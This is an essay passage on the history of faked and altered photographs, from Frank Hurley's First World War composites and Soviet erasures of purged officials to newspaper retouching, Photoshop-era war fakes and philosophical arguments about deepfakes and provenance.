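Hurley recorded the conditions of the permission in his diary. Each picture's title had to state how many negatives he had used, and every part had to come from real action. Australian headquarters had accepted disclosure instead of banning manipulation. Viewers would know that a picture was a composite, but they would have to trust Hurley about where its parts came from.

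### How Hurley assembled "The Raid"

The largest of the six was "The Raid", which Hurley made from twelve negatives and showed at the Grafton Galleries in May 1918. It was more than 20 feet wide and 15 feet high. It shows two waves of Australian infantry leaving their trenches under shellfire, with bombers flying low overhead and an enemy aeroplane burning on the ground.

In composite printing, a darkroom worker usually exposes part of a sheet of photographic paper through one negative while shading the rest, then changes the negative and exposes another part. Hurley began with three photographs, taken in quick succession, of one group of soldiers going over the top. He used the last two for the foreground, so the same men appear twice, as two lines of attackers. Then he added the aircraft, shrapnel and smoke. The Anzac Portal, an Australian government website, shows the finished picture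 beside one of these source photographs.

Jolly thinks the soldiers were probably training or re-enacting an attack. The Australian War Records Section filed the three photographs out of sequence. A photographer in such an exposed position would rarely have survived long enough to take three pictures. The ground also looks dry, but Jolly describes the battle as a fight through mud in torrential rain. The evidence is not conclusive, but it makes a good case that Hurley broke his promise about real action.

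The aircraft are suspicious too. Hurley later exhibited them separately as a view over the tail of a leading aeroplane. According to Jolly, Hurley did not fly until he went to Palestine at the end of 1917, so either the caption was false or the photograph had nothing to do with the battle in Flanders.

### The censor's ruling

While Hurley was in Palestine, Beaverbrook was planning a January 1918 exhibition of photographs from across the British Empire. He wanted to keep the Canadians' right to show composites. "Fake them," he told a meeting, according to Bean's diary for 20 November 1917. Beaverbrook also asked the chief censor how the army would treat such pictures.

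Jolly quotes the reply from a note by Brigadier-General Charteris at army headquarters. The censors had to approve any picture, composite or single, that was presented as an actual scene on the Western Front. If the Canadians exhibited composites "clearly marked as such", the censors needed to have passed only the separate photographs. Labelling a composite therefore spared the Canadians a second inspection. The ruling did not forbid unmarked composites, provided a censor had approved the finished picture.

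The date of the note is uncertain. Jolly's footnote gives 6 January 1917, but his account places it between the meeting in November and the exhibition in January 1918. People can easily write the old year in the first week of January, so 1918 seems more likely. The earlier date is still possible because Castle's first exhibition had opened the month before, and in January 1917 Charteris was already complaining to Beaverbrook about lies in a newspaper interview with a film cameraman.

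The year Charteris wrote his ruling affects how we judge the Vimy Ridge picture, which the Canadians exhibited in July 1917. If he wrote it in 1917, they needed either a label or approval of the finished composite. If he wrote it in 1918, they exhibited the picture before the ruling existed.

### How the labels disappeared

Beaverbrook became Britain's first Minister of Information in early 1918. That March his ministry exhibited "Dreadnoughts of the Battlefield", a hand-coloured picture of tanks that measured 23 feet 6 inches by 17 feet and took the title of largest photograph in the world. It was a composite, probably organised by Castle. The General Staff had asked for it to be identified as one, but the ministry told visitors that it was a photograph taken during a recent advance. A quarter of a million people saw the exhibition in two months, and the King spent a long time in front of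 the tank picture.

The exhibition raised £7,000 for charity, and the earlier exhibition with the Vimy Ridge picture had raised £1,100. Composites on this scale required a specialist printing firm, Raines & Co of Ealing, and much skilled labour. These requirements would have been a serious obstacle for a private forger, but a government office with paying visitors could treat the expense as an investment.

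The Australians did better. In the London catalogue of May 1918 they described "The Raid" as "A large composite picture", which kept the most important part of the agreement, although the entry that Jolly reproduces does not give the number of negatives. They also tried to title re-enactments honestly. They presented a picture of men pretending to charge at Gallipoli as an illustration of "how" the Australians had charged.

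Some re-enactments got through with careless, misleading titles. Officers who visited the exhibition noticed, and Captain Treloar of the Australian War Records Section passed on their complaints. The officers knew that certain pictures could not be true, and this had made them doubt all the others, including genuine photographs.

Bean also disliked the exhibition because he thought it advertised Hurley, and he resolved to keep Hurley from managing it in Australia. Hurley resigned in July 1918, but he got permission to make smaller copies of the pictures, including the composites, for his private use. He exhibited them at Kodak's gallery in Sydney early in 1919.

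In the Sydney catalogue, Hurley admitted to making "several composite pictures" from a number of negatives, but did not say which ones they were. He also repeated the claim that every element came from action, and said that the Australian commander had approved the composites. Newspapers and magazines then reproduced them widely, only sometimes mentioning that they were composites. One newspaper reviewer, relying on the word of a returned soldier, assured readers that the photographs were taken at great risk and not "faked from a safe position behind the lines", although the soldiers in "The Raid" were very probably in such a position.

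The pictures had lost their labels in several ways. The notice was in the catalogue or the title, so an editor could print the picture without it, and nobody had to forge or remove a label. Modern labelling rules have to deal with the same weakness. "The Raid" later went by at least two other names, one of them "Over the Top". Hurley also exhibited a detail of the composite as a separate picture, under the title "A wave of infantry going over the top to resist a counter attack, Zonnebeke".

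### A rehearsal in a paddock

Hurley published his defence in an Australian photographic magazine in February 1919. He argued that a modern battle was too big for a single negative because the men were scattered, haze covered everything and shells would not burst where the photographer needed them. A photographer might press the shutter as soldiers went over the top with bombers overhead and shells falling all round, then develop the plate and find a few figures against a blur that might be "a rehearsal in a paddock". Hurley said that by combining negatives of separate incidents, he could give people some idea of what the battle had looked like.

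Much of this is fair. Official photographers used slow glass plates and wide-angle lenses, many raids took place in the dark, and snipers and shrapnel kept forcing them to take cover. Castle wrote that he had found less to photograph at the Somme than at any other battle he had seen. An unaltered negative could also give a false impression, because an attack that killed hundreds of men might look like a few people crossing a field.

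But Hurley's argument works only if the pieces of the composite come from the battle, and the soldiers in "The Raid" were probably photographed at a rehearsal, perhaps in a paddock. The argument also gives no reason to leave out the label, since viewers who know that a picture is a composite can still learn from it what an attack was like. Hurley had also walked among soldiers at the London exhibition in civilian clothes, listening to their comments, and he felt justified when they approved. The soldiers could judge whether the scene resembled an attack, but they couldn't tell from the print whether that attack had taken place.

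Bean responded in 1923 by devoting a volume of Australia's official history to 753 photographs, each with a detailed caption. He stated that nobody had retouched them except to repair scratches and other flaws in the negatives. Jolly concedes that many of Wilkins's record photographs also look like rehearsals in a paddock, and mean little without Bean's captions. Much of the interest of these pictures came from their provenance, which took years of careful work to establish.

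In August 1921 Bean's war museum opened an exhibition in Melbourne of pictures selected from a collection of 20,000 negatives, and 83,000 people came in five weeks. The museum's staff had indexed the soldiers in the photographs so that visitors could look for a particular man. Hundreds of relatives used the index to find real photographs of men who had been killed or were missing, whereas three years earlier New York newspapers had described mothers finding their dead sons in Castle's staged charge.

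## People removed from Soviet photographs

In the Soviet Union of the 1930s, officials searched photographs for people the state had killed and removed them. Castle and Hurley had wanted their composites to look more like war, but the Soviet removals were meant to change the record of who had been present. The Soviet state ran the newspapers, the publishing houses, the censorship office and the archives, so it could alter a picture, print the new version and lock away the old one.

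### Removing a person by hand

The art departments of newspapers and state publishers did most of this work. David King, a British designer who spent decades collecting Soviet pictures, described the routine to Groves (2003), in *How David King Became a Collector*. An order came down not to show a certain person in a photograph, and someone in the department cut him out or removed him with an airbrush, a small gun that sprays a fine mist of paint. The retouchers already had the skill because they spent long hours smoothing complexions. In The Photographers' Gallery's *David King* (2005), King says Stalin's pockmarked face was especially demanding.

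*Virtual Reality* (Waschik, 2010), a study of Soviet picture censorship, reproduces two versions of a photograph of party leaders on Lenin's mausoleum in the late 1920s. Someone has marked several heads with crosses on the first version, and those people are missing from the second.

To remove a person from a photograph, a retoucher could cut the figure out of a print with a scalpel or spray over it. Then he had to paint in the background the person had hidden, using greys that matched the surroundings. If the gap was in the middle of a row, he could cut out the remaining figures and move them closer together. Once he had rephotographed the result, new prints showed no cut edges or raised paint.

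Painting the missing background was often the hardest part. The historian Robert Conquest, reviewing King's work for the Hoover Institution, describes a group portrait of the Soviet premier, Vyacheslav Molotov, with Uzbek party leaders. When retouchers removed one man from it, they had to invent part of another man's suit. They also made mistakes. Tatyana Tolstaya, who examined King's pictures with a magnifying glass for The New York Review of Books, found a stray knee sticking out of someone else's clothes. She also found a man whose collar was white with snow in one photograph and black in another taken about 30 seconds later, because the retouchers had forgotten to paint the snow back in. King believed that they sometimes left such fragments deliberately, so that people in the future would know someone was missing. He may be right, but haste would leave the same traces.

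### The commissar on the canal

The best-known removal was from a photograph that Cal State LA dates to 22 April 1937. The original shows Molotov, the defence commissar Kliment Voroshilov, Stalin and, on the right, Nikolai Yezhov walking beside the Moscow-Volga Canal. Yezhov ran the secret police, the NKVD, and was directing the mass arrests and executions of Stalin's Great Purge.

NewseumED's *Photographic Lies in Stalin's Russia* notes that Yezhov had also been commissar of water transport. He soon fell from favour himself, and the state executed him in 1940. DJangi reports that the photograph appeared in print in 1937 and again in 1940, the second time without him. Retouchers had painted canal water where he had stood. He was fairly easy to remove because he stood at the end of the row, so they didn't have to repaint anyone else.

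The altered picture signaled to adults in 1940 that they should stop mentioning Yezhov. It can't have persuaded many of them that he had never existed, since he had been one of the most feared men in the country. Trotsky and Kamenev remained in official history as villains, but Conquest says that Yezhov and several members of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, disappeared from it for decades.

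### Lenin's speech of 5 May 1920

On 5 May 1920, Lenin spoke from a wooden platform in front of the Bolshoi Theatre in Moscow to troops leaving to fight Poland. A photographer, probably Grigory Goldstein, caught him leaning out over the crowd, with Leon Trotsky, who led the Red Army, and Lev Kamenev, another senior Bolshevik, on the platform steps. Waschik traced what publishers did with the scene over the next seventy years.

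| Year | What readers saw |
|---|---|
| 1923 | The photograph, slightly trimmed, with Trotsky and Kamenev on the steps |
| 1927 | Another frame from the same series, with Trotsky facing forward |
| 1934 | A black-and-white reproduction of a painting of the speech, with neither man |
| 1970 | The left half of the photograph, which leaves out the steps |
| 1974 | The photograph, trimmed on all sides, with empty steps painted in |
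| 1990 | The unaltered photograph |

Stalin's government expelled Trotsky from the country in January 1929, which made it impossible to publish his picture. For the tenth anniversary of Lenin's death in 1934, the Politburo wanted an album of every surviving photograph of him. That album did not appear, because nobody could settle which pictures were politically acceptable. Readers instead got Isaak Brodsky's painting, in an album called *Lenin in Visual Art*. Brodsky turned the whole crowd towards Lenin, added flags and gave him a pose that appears in none of the photographs. In black and white the painting could pass for a photograph at first glance, and only the album's title indicated, indirectly, that it was a painting.

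The retouched version of this scene that Waschik reproduces, with Trotsky removed, came out in 1974, 21 years after Stalin's death. Earlier ones may exist, but in the publications he follows from the 1930s, editors left the photograph out instead. This makes it doubtful that the removal is one of the earliest examples of Stalinist retouching, as NewseumED calls it. Retouching certainly continued after Stalin's death. NewseumED also shows a picture of Lenin in Red Square in 1919 from which retouchers removed Trotsky and Kamenev for a book published in 1967.

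### Calling in the old copies

Retouching a picture is not much use if people can compare it with an earlier version they own. In early 1935 Boris Volin, head of the censorship office, Glavlit, ordered his staff to confiscate works by Trotsky and his allies from every library and bookshop, along with posters and portraits that showed them. By the end of 1938, according to Waschik, the censors had destroyed well over 10,000 titles by more than 3,500 authors. He thinks the true figure was much higher, because at the peak they removed everything an author had written and did not keep a full count. They also cut pages out of new books and sometimes pulped a whole edition. Tolstaya notes that even books attacking Trotsky disappeared, including *Trotskyists: Enemies of the People*.

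The censors could not keep up with the arrests. In 1936 Glavlit published its lists of banned works, and librarians, booksellers and teachers began to clear their own shelves. They were so frightened that they threw out ordinary schoolbooks, classics of Marxism and the works of officials still in power. Glavlit made the lists secret again in March 1938. That year censors held posters up to the light to look for Trotsky's profile in the outlines of banners and islands, yet his books were still turning up in libraries.

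Private owners did much of the remaining censorship. The artist Alexander Rodchenko designed *Ten Years of Uzbekistan*, an album published in Russian in 1934. When Stalin purged the Uzbek leadership in 1937, the album became illegal, and Rodchenko covered the faces of the condemned in his own copy with thick black ink. Dartmouth College's Rauner Library (2014) has a copy that seems to come from a later printing, with the dead officials neatly removed. Anastas Mikoyan, one of the party's most senior men, blacked out faces in his private archive.

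Fear of the police explains most of this, but owners had other motives. King thought that people attacked a face with scissors or ink to show their loyalty. Denis Skopin, who studied 57 altered group photographs, argues that the practice was neither censorship nor vandalism. History News Network's *A Historian of Photographic Defacement in the USSR Faces His Own Erasure* (2023), a review of his book, adds that families often hid their changes, for instance by painting a curtain over a relative, perhaps to protect that person. Blotting out a face with ink took none of the training that retouching at *Pravda* required, but it left an obvious sign that someone had been removed.

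Withdrawing the old copies from libraries took far more labour than retouching the new ones. An image generator could now do the retouching in seconds, but it could not withdraw the old copies.

### The flag on the Reichstag

Yevgeny Khaldei's picture of Soviet soldiers raising a flag over the Reichstag, the German parliament building, is the one famous war photograph in this group. Khaldei was a naval lieutenant who worked for the state news agency, TASS. According to RealClearHistory's *Iconic Soviet Photo Was Doctored* (2018), he reached the building early on 2 May 1945, three hours after the last German commander in Berlin had surrendered. Some shooting continued in the city. Khaldei had brought a flag that a tailor he knew in Moscow had sewn from red tablecloths. He persuaded a young soldier to pose with it on the roof, two others joined them, and he used a whole 36-exposure roll.

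Khaldei then altered the picture. One of the soldiers was wearing a watch on each wrist, which suggested he had been looting. The Local's *New truth revealed about famous WWII Reichstag photo* (2008) says that Khaldei noticed this while developing the film and scratched the second watch off the negative. Tolstaya, summarising a book about Khaldei, credits a censor. For later versions, Khaldei added clouds of smoke and replaced the flag with a larger one that filled with wind.

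The smoke made the scene look more dangerous, and the staging made it look as if Khaldei had been there when the Reichstag fell. But Soviet soldiers had captured the building, so neither change misled viewers about who had won. Removing the watch was worse, because it destroyed evidence of a possible crime by the victors. It was also the smallest change, and a photographer with the negative could make it without an art department. Anyone with a signed file from the camera could have seen the second watch, though the signature alone would not have exposed the staging.

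Ernst Volland, who helped organise a Khaldei exhibition in Berlin, calls the picture "120 percent propaganda" in The Moscow Times' *Iconic but Staged War Photo Honored in Berlin*. He says Stalin badly wanted a picture of the red flag on the Reichstag. The exhibition also included a view of the Brandenburg Gate with a tank from another photograph and painted-in aeroplanes. Volland recalled that when people questioned a picture, Khaldei would answer that it was a good photo and he had made it.

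Most of the other famous Soviet alterations are political portraits. An essay republished by Bunk calls the darkroom work done for dictators such as Stalin "strikingly petty", because it mostly smoothed wrinkles and removed officials who had fallen out of favour. Even the picture of May 1920 shows a speech to soldiers, not a battle. These portraits, often retouched years after the event, therefore don't show whether the difficulty of forgery kept false battle pictures rare, or how quickly such a picture might mislead people during a war. They are better evidence of what happens when a single authority makes the pictures, alters them and keeps the originals. Such control matters in wartime too, because armies often supply the pictures and decide which to release.

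### How David King found the originals

King first went to Moscow in 1970 to collect pictures of Lenin for *The Sunday Times Magazine*. He got plenty of help with Lenin, but when he asked for photographs of Trotsky, archive staff told him they knew nothing or had nothing on people "of little importance". Tate, which now owns his collection, says he had to look in the West for unaltered pictures.

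King found these prints in the West because the Communist International, an organisation that promoted revolution abroad, had sent large numbers of photographs, books and magazines there as Soviet propaganda during the 1920s and 1930s. When Stalin's police later arrested the people in them, nobody in Moscow could get the copies back. King bought them decades later from second-hand bookshops, junk shops, news agency archives and old socialists. The stamps and labels on the backs of his prints show how many sources they came from. He compared these prints with the versions he had collected in the Soviet Union to see what the retouchers had changed, and published the comparisons in *The Commissar Vanishes* in 1997.

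More material came out after Mikhail Gorbachev loosened censorship in the late 1980s. Some of it had survived because people had hidden it at great risk. The artist Sergei Pichugin had pasted white card over his portrait of Trotsky, hiding it for more than half a century. Still, King needed years to find a clean copy of Rodchenko's album.

The state had also kept some originals. Goldstein's glass negative from May 1920 survived in the closed stacks of the party's archive. Glavlit had approved closed collections like this in 1938, partly to bring some order to the confiscations, and these collections saved a great deal from destruction. In 1990 the unaltered photograph appeared in a book by the same editors who had published the censored versions.

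All this depended on originals happening to survive. Conquest believes that if the altered version of a picture had been the only one to survive, researchers would have accepted it. Adams (2014) similarly argues in *The vanished and the defaced* that King's book could not exist if no unaltered prints had survived.

### When the forger keeps the archive

The Soviet case suggests that forgery could do harm before it became cheap. Removing someone convincingly took trained staff, and a private forger had no way to recall the earlier copies. The skill was not a state secret. In 1917 someone altered a souvenir postcard of soldiers in Petrograd so that a jeweller's sign advertising watches read "Struggle for your rights". But few people could both use that skill and control what everyone else saw, which gave the advantage to the forger with the most resources.

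The case is just as much a problem for provenance, because the party and the state controlled the records. Anyone in the Soviet Union who wanted to check where a picture of Lenin came from had to ask the party's archive or read the caption in a state album. The editors of the 1970 album printed half of Goldstein's photograph without marking it as a fragment. Beside it they gave accurate dimensions for the whole photograph, which readers were not allowed to see. If the publisher had been able to sign its pictures cryptographically, it could have put valid signatures on both the cropped picture in 1970 and the painted steps in 1974. A government that signs its own images today could also sign altered ones.

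Supporters of provenance can reply that the problem was having only one record-keeper. If several independent holders had kept signed copies from the start, the party could not have altered them all. King's work supports this, and so do the censors' complaints. In early 1938 the agency that exported Soviet films told the party's Central Committee that it was practically impossible to censor films already showing abroad. Officials considered sending specially trained staff from Soviet trade missions to cut the films. They would have had to deal with 404 passages in films from 1937 alone.

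Signatures would have made those foreign copies more useful. A Soviet official could claim that King's print was the forgery, and King had to answer with the number and variety of his sources. A dated signature from Goldstein's camera would have shown which version came first.

But the people who hold copies have to be out of the forger's reach. Thousands of people owned the banned albums and defaced them because the police could punish them for what was on their shelves. Holders of such photographs still face danger. Many of the photographs in Skopin's study came from Memorial, a Russian human rights organisation that documented Soviet terror. Russia's Supreme Court ordered Memorial's closure, and in October 2022 the organisation was in a Moscow court fighting the seizure of its assets.

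Someone also has to compare the copies and be free to publish the result. In the 1970s *Spaceflight*, a British magazine, printed pairs of Soviet group photographs in which a cosmonaut visible in one version had been replaced in the other by a pillar or an aeroplane window. The Soviet Union still existed then, but few of the magazine's readers can have lived there. Conquest complains that even western admirers who studied the country closely failed to notice when half its leadership vanished. Soviet readers did not see Trotsky back on the steps in an official album until 1990.

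Finally, the copies have to leave the photographer's hands before anyone alters the picture. Yezhov's portrait had already been in print for three years when retouchers removed him. If The Local's account is right, Khaldei scratched out the watch before his picture was first published, so a reader who compared every printed copy would have found them all the same. Only the unretouched picture could show the change, and a generated image may have no earlier version.

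## Retouching in the press, from engravings to Photoshop

The Soviet state could alter a photograph and withdraw the older copies because it tolerated no rival publishers. Newspapers in the United States and western Europe had rivals that could gain by exposing a fake. Faking photographs became easier for newspapers twice. In the 1880s, presses began to print photographs directly, so a retoucher's paint came out looking like part of the photograph. About a century later, newsrooms began to edit pictures on computers. These two changes are the closest precedent for image generators.

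### Appert's prisoners

Making a convincing composite once took a good deal of money. Eugène Appert, who faked atrocity scenes after the fall of the Paris Commune in 1871, began by photographing real prisoners. *Eugène Appert, who photoshopped the Paris Commune* (Clifford, 2025) describes how Appert paid heavily for a licence to enter the prisons where the government was holding thousands of Communards. He and an assistant pinned a plain sheet to the wall of the yard and put a chair in front of it. He offered the sitters as many free prints as they liked, but did not tell them what else he planned to do with their portraits. Many asked their relatives to bring clean clothes, because they wanted to look respectable or to leave their families a keepsake.

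Appert pasted the prisoners' heads onto actors' bodies, then painted in smoke, blood and shadows. The Met's *Recreations of the Fall of the Paris Commune* counts nine pictures in his series "Crimes de la Commune". The killings were real, but he changed how they happened. An angry crowd had shot two generals one after the other, but Appert showed them dying together in front of an orderly firing squad, as if the Commune had sentenced them. The compositing is visible in his picture of a women's prison, where the same dress appears twice in the front row.

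It is hard to tell how many people Appert fooled. In Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* (2023), a short essay, Joshua Habgood-Coote writes that the pictures seem to have convinced much of the French public, but he leaves the question open in his longer paper. Some historians doubt that Appert was trying to hide his method. Later viewers had less chance of recognising that method. In the 1930s one historian took the composites for real photographs of staged events, and in the 1970s some publishers were still printing them as authentic documents.

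In December 1871 the government banned the sale of pictures of the Commune. The Met treats the ban as proof that Appert's propaganda worked. But the ban also covered genuine pictures, and Clifford thinks the government simply wanted to move on, so the ban is weak evidence about whether buyers believed the fakes.

Amateurs could not afford to make fakes like Appert's, but copying them took only a print and a camera. Appert sold thousands of prints, and other sellers copied them illegally. He ended up deep in debt, while his pictures circulated as postcards into the twentieth century.

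### Half-tones and hand-drawn news

Newspapers in 1871 could have printed Appert's composites only as engravings, which readers would not have mistaken for photographs. With the half-tone process, readers lost that visible difference, because the press reproduced a retoucher's paint and the photograph under it in the same grey dots.

Newspapers routinely retouched photographs in the late nineteenth century. Stephen Horgan, an engraver, wrote in 1884 that "All photographs are altered to a greater or lesser degree" before a newspaper prints them. Habgood-Coote quotes him alongside an editor's 1898 remark that "everybody 'fakes'", and suggests that the American illustrated press of those years is the best historical model for a world full of deepfakes, which are false videos or sound recordings made with AI.

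The comparison is weaker than it looks. *I believe in faking* (Tucher, 2017), a study based on American trade journals, quotes the editor's remark as a comment on photographers in general, most of whom were improving portraits and landscapes. It also finds that photographs were almost absent from the mass daily papers of the 1880s and 1890s. Editors and readers preferred drawings because half-tones were often murky, while an artist could untangle the legs of a galloping horse or leave out some of the horror of a murder scene. In 1897 the New York Herald no longer routinely sent its artists out with reporters and instead expected the artists to work out what a story must have looked like. Readers of these papers therefore saw many invented pictures but few they had reason to take for untouched photographs.

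War films were a closer match because audiences expected a camera to have been at the scene. Habgood-Coote notes that film-makers covering the Spanish-American War of 1898 staged cavalry charges and used toy boats for naval battles.

### How "fake" became an insult

American reporters borrowed the word "fake" from the theatre and the underworld in the 1880s and at first used it cheerfully. Tucher explains that it meant adding or improving details to make a story livelier. An 1894 handbook told young journalists that they could use their imagination as long as the essentials were true. One trade journal recommended turning a scandal's 23-year-old "washed-out blonde" into a 16-year-old brunette. By the late 1890s, newspapers that promoted themselves as factual had turned the word into a reproach, and even the sensational papers were disowning the practice.

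Photographers took up the word "faking" just as reporters were dropping it. In 1902 a speaker told the Photographers' Association of America "I believe in faking", by which he meant improving a picture by any means available, and the audience reportedly responded with enthusiasm. A year later the art photographer Edward Steichen argued that every photograph is a fake, because the photographer's choices shape it from start to finish. Skilful handwork also set these photographers apart from hobbyists with cheap Kodaks.

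News photographers needed a different reputation. An artist could draw a rhinoceros at home, but a photographer had to go and find one. This gave photographers an advantage only if people believed they had been there, so they denounced faking loudly and often. Their trade journals exposed a newspaper that had printed a picture of the wrong burning city, another that had removed a crowd of onlookers from a picture of the King of England inspecting a machine gun, and a third that had paid a young woman ten dollars to hang by the neck for a few seconds, posing as a suicide. These were a false caption, an excision and a staged scene, so the taboo covered deceptions that had always been easy and that a shortage of darkroom skill could never have prevented.

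Tucher's evidence shows what photographers claimed in public, but not how often they broke their own rule. She notes that some reporters kept inventing details and denied it. The cause of the change is also open to argument. An essay in The Conversation (2024) credits social norms, not new technology, with ending the practice, but Tucher also gives weight to lighter cameras, faster shutters, roll film and the agencies that began to distribute pictures. Faking was easier to give up once a camera could capture a moving crowd. A camera still could not easily show a whole battle in 1917, when Bean and Hurley argued over composites.

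The norm did not reach every newspaper either. In the 1920s and 1930s the New York Evening Graphic illustrated scandals with what it called composographs. Its staff photographed posed actors, added the faces of the real people from stock photographs, and printed the result as news. In January 1927 the paper used one to depict the marital troubles of "Daddy" Browning, a rich New Yorker, and his teenage wife, "Peaches". Appert had used the same method, but a newspaper could now deliver the picture to a mass audience in a day. Composographs often showed women in sexual scenes, and readers nicknamed the paper the Porno-Graphic. The paper profited from its bad reputation, so professional disgrace could not stop it, though the reputation did warn readers.

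### Do recordings rest on trust in people?

Philosophers disagree about what this history means for deepfakes. Regina Rini's *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020) starts from the fact that we learn most of what we know about public events from other people. We can reasonably rely on them partly because people who lie or speak carelessly risk their reputations. Rini argues that sound and video recordings strengthen this arrangement. They can settle disputes, as when a White House tape ended months of denials by Richard Nixon, and they make people more careful in the first place, since anyone might be recording.

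Rini thinks a recording can act as a check on other people's claims because watching it is more like seeing an event than hearing someone describe it. She expects deepfakes to change that through a series of public quarrels over whether some important recording is genuine. People will learn to treat a recording as one more claim, only as reliable as the person who made it, and it will no longer work as a check. This could happen even if nobody ever believed a deepfake.

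How hard a recording is to forge affects how much it can prove. In 2016 Donald Trump's campaign denied that its manager, Corey Lewandowski, had grabbed a reporter's arm, and said no camera had caught it. Journalists then found two videos from different angles. Rini says these were convincing because nobody could have faked such videos overnight, which is no longer a safe assumption. In Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), Don Fallis, another philosopher, similarly said that easily made fakes would make videos and photographs "no more evidential, no more probative, than a drawing".

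Rini considers the objection that people have known for a century that photographs can be deceptive, and public life has survived. She replies that video is more gripping than a still picture, and that AI can produce fakes in bulk and tailor them to each new challenge. She also suggests that Photoshop may already have reduced photographs to the level of testimony, and that people now rely on video to check them. If she is right, easily made fake video also harms the credibility of still photographs, even unaltered ones.

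Habgood-Coote thinks Rini starts from a mistaken view of trust. When someone reads a thermometer, she relies on the people who designed, made and maintained it, though she could not name them. He argues that photographs and videos depend on people in the same way. They are good evidence when the people who make and publish them follow suitable rules, and when others punish those who don't. On this view, deepfakes make an imperfect practice somewhat worse. Anyone who thinks deepfakes destroy the practice must explain how people learned anything from photographs in periods when retouching was routine.

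The press history supports him on this point. In 1869, after William Mumler went on trial in New York for selling portraits with ghosts in them, the New York World asked who could trust a photograph again. Thirty years later, a former president of the Photographers' Association boasted that the public regarded the camera as "the embodiment of the truth". He had an interest in believing this, but trust had plainly not collapsed.

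Still, Rini could accept most of this. A reader who trusts a news photograph because a respectable paper printed it is relying on the paper's word, and Rini fears that viewers will have to rely on someone's word for video too. The disagreement is over whether pictures can check people's claims if trust in the pictures also depends on people. They often can, provided the photographers are independent of the person making the claim. The videos of Lewandowski would have been much weaker evidence if they had come from a rival campaign.

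Rini is also right that some people would lose more than others. Videos of police violence have helped Black Americans when the public would not take their word for what happened. A bystander who films an air strike is in a similar position, because no newspaper vouches for the recording.

### Norms without a profession

Habgood-Coote suggests repeating what the news photographers did, by making "deepfake" a term of disgrace and encouraging communities to police the practice. His example is #YourSlipIsShowing, a hashtag that Shafiqah Hudson and I'Nasah Crockett started in 2014 to expose Twitter users pretending to be Black.

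The hashtag shows that people can expose fakes without belonging to a profession. But the safety burden fell on the community the impostors imitated, and an exposed impostor could open another account. A news photographer could not start again so easily, because he worked under his own name, needed editors to buy his next picture, and had competitors who were glad to expose him. The norm also benefited those who followed it by setting a small group apart from everyone else with a camera, which a rule that covered everyone could not do.

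Even inside the profession, the norm needs a lot of enforcement. Tucher reports that World Press Photo, which runs the best-known contest for news photographers, disqualified 20 per cent of its finalists in 2015, mostly for excessive editing. It then published a detailed code explaining what counts as manipulation, but still disqualified 16 per cent the following year. These entrants had reputations and careers to protect, and knew that experts would examine their work. Many had probably only overdone the contrast or removed a small detail, but a forger with no reputation or career to protect has much less reason to hold back.

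Habgood-Coote's other proposals do not depend on shame. He would remove the financial incentives for deepfake pornography, ban deepfake forums from mainstream sites and take down open-source tools. Banning forums controls distribution, while taking down tools controls generation. He thinks these measures might work better than detection software and cost less. In 2023 he noted that a realistic deepfake required many pictures of the target, a powerful computer and know-how, and that the know-how might become rarer if its practitioners had nowhere to meet. This argument is weaker now, because anyone can get most of the know-how by downloading an open-weight model.

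Norms can still work at the point of publication, because an editor can refuse an anonymous forger's picture without having to shame him. Tucher is not hopeful about this either, since newspapers short of money have been dismissing their staff photographers and relying on passers-by with phones.

### Photoshop reaches the newsroom

Computers began to make photographs easier to alter in the 1980s. In 1982 *National Geographic* moved two pyramids closer together to fit its cover, which caused an outcry, and in 1985 the *Whole Earth Review* announced "the end of photography as evidence of anything". Barrie (2025), in *What the Photoshop Panic Should Have Taught Us About AI*, suggests that the alarm later faded because people tried the software themselves and found that a good fake was still hard to make.

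In 2004 a composite photograph spread online that showed John Kerry, then running for president, on a platform with the actress Jane Fonda at a protest against the Vietnam War. The forger had added a false Associated Press credit. Barrie notes that *The New York Times* wrote about the picture a week before it was debunked. The agency's name was valuable to a forger because its photographers had a reputation for not faking pictures, and anyone could type it under an image.

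In the same decade, three altered war pictures got past professional editors.

Brian Walski, a staff photographer for the *Los Angeles Times*, photographed a British soldier signalling to a crowd of civilians to take cover near Basra in southern Iraq on 30 March 2003. The soldier's gesture was stronger in one frame, and a man carrying a child stood out better in another, so Walski combined the two on his laptop. The *Los Angeles Times* put the composite on its front page the next day, as did its sister paper, the *Hartford Courant*. A *Courant* employee noticed that some people in the background appeared twice. Walski admitted what he had done, and the *Los Angeles Times* dismissed him on 1 April. It printed both original frames beside the composite on 2 April.

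Adnan Hajj, a Lebanese freelance photographer, sent Reuters a picture of Beirut after an Israeli air raid on 5 August 2006. He had made the smoke thicker and darker with Photoshop's clone tool, which copies one patch of a picture onto another, leaving the same curls of smoke repeated up the column. Bloggers spotted the pattern within a day. Reuters withdrew the picture on 6 August, sent out the unaltered version and stopped working with Hajj, who said he had only been trying to remove dust marks. Bloggers then found a second altered picture. Hajj had photographed an Israeli jet dropping one flare and copied the flare to make three, which the caption called missiles. On 7 August Reuters removed all 920 of his pictures from sale, including genuine photographs of the war.

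On 9 July 2008 Sepah News, an outlet of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, published a photograph of four missiles rising from the desert. Agence France-Presse (AFP) sent it to newspapers around the world. Patrick Witty, then a picture editor at *The New York Times*, thought it looked slightly wrong. He copied and pasted parts of it in Photoshop and found that someone had made the second missile from the right by combining parts of two others. His paper kept the picture off its front page, but the *Los Angeles Times*, the *Chicago Tribune* and *The Boston Globe* ran it on theirs. AFP retracted it on 10 July. Another version of the picture, which Witty says the Iranian government eventually released, showed that one missile had failed to launch.

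These fakes did different kinds of harm. Walski wanted a better composition, and Hajj exaggerated a real air raid. The Iranian picture hid a military failure from the countries the test was meant to frighten.

Exposing the manipulation took a day or two in each case, compared with more than half a century for Castle's composites. Computers had made checking easier too, since anyone could enlarge a picture on screen, compare two patches and publish their findings that afternoon. This counts against the idea that fakes must always be harder to detect than to make, although the comparison leaves out any fakes from those years that nobody caught.

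But the critics found all three fakes because the forgers had visibly repeated parts of the picture. An image generator can draw new smoke and new bystanders, so a fake may contain no repeated patch. Witty doubts that anyone would have discovered his examples if the forgers had had today's AI. The methods that quickly exposed Photoshop fakes are therefore no longer reliable, though original files still are when they exist. Walski's two frames, Hajj's unaltered picture and the photograph of the missile on the ground each showed exactly what someone had changed.

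### What news agencies now require

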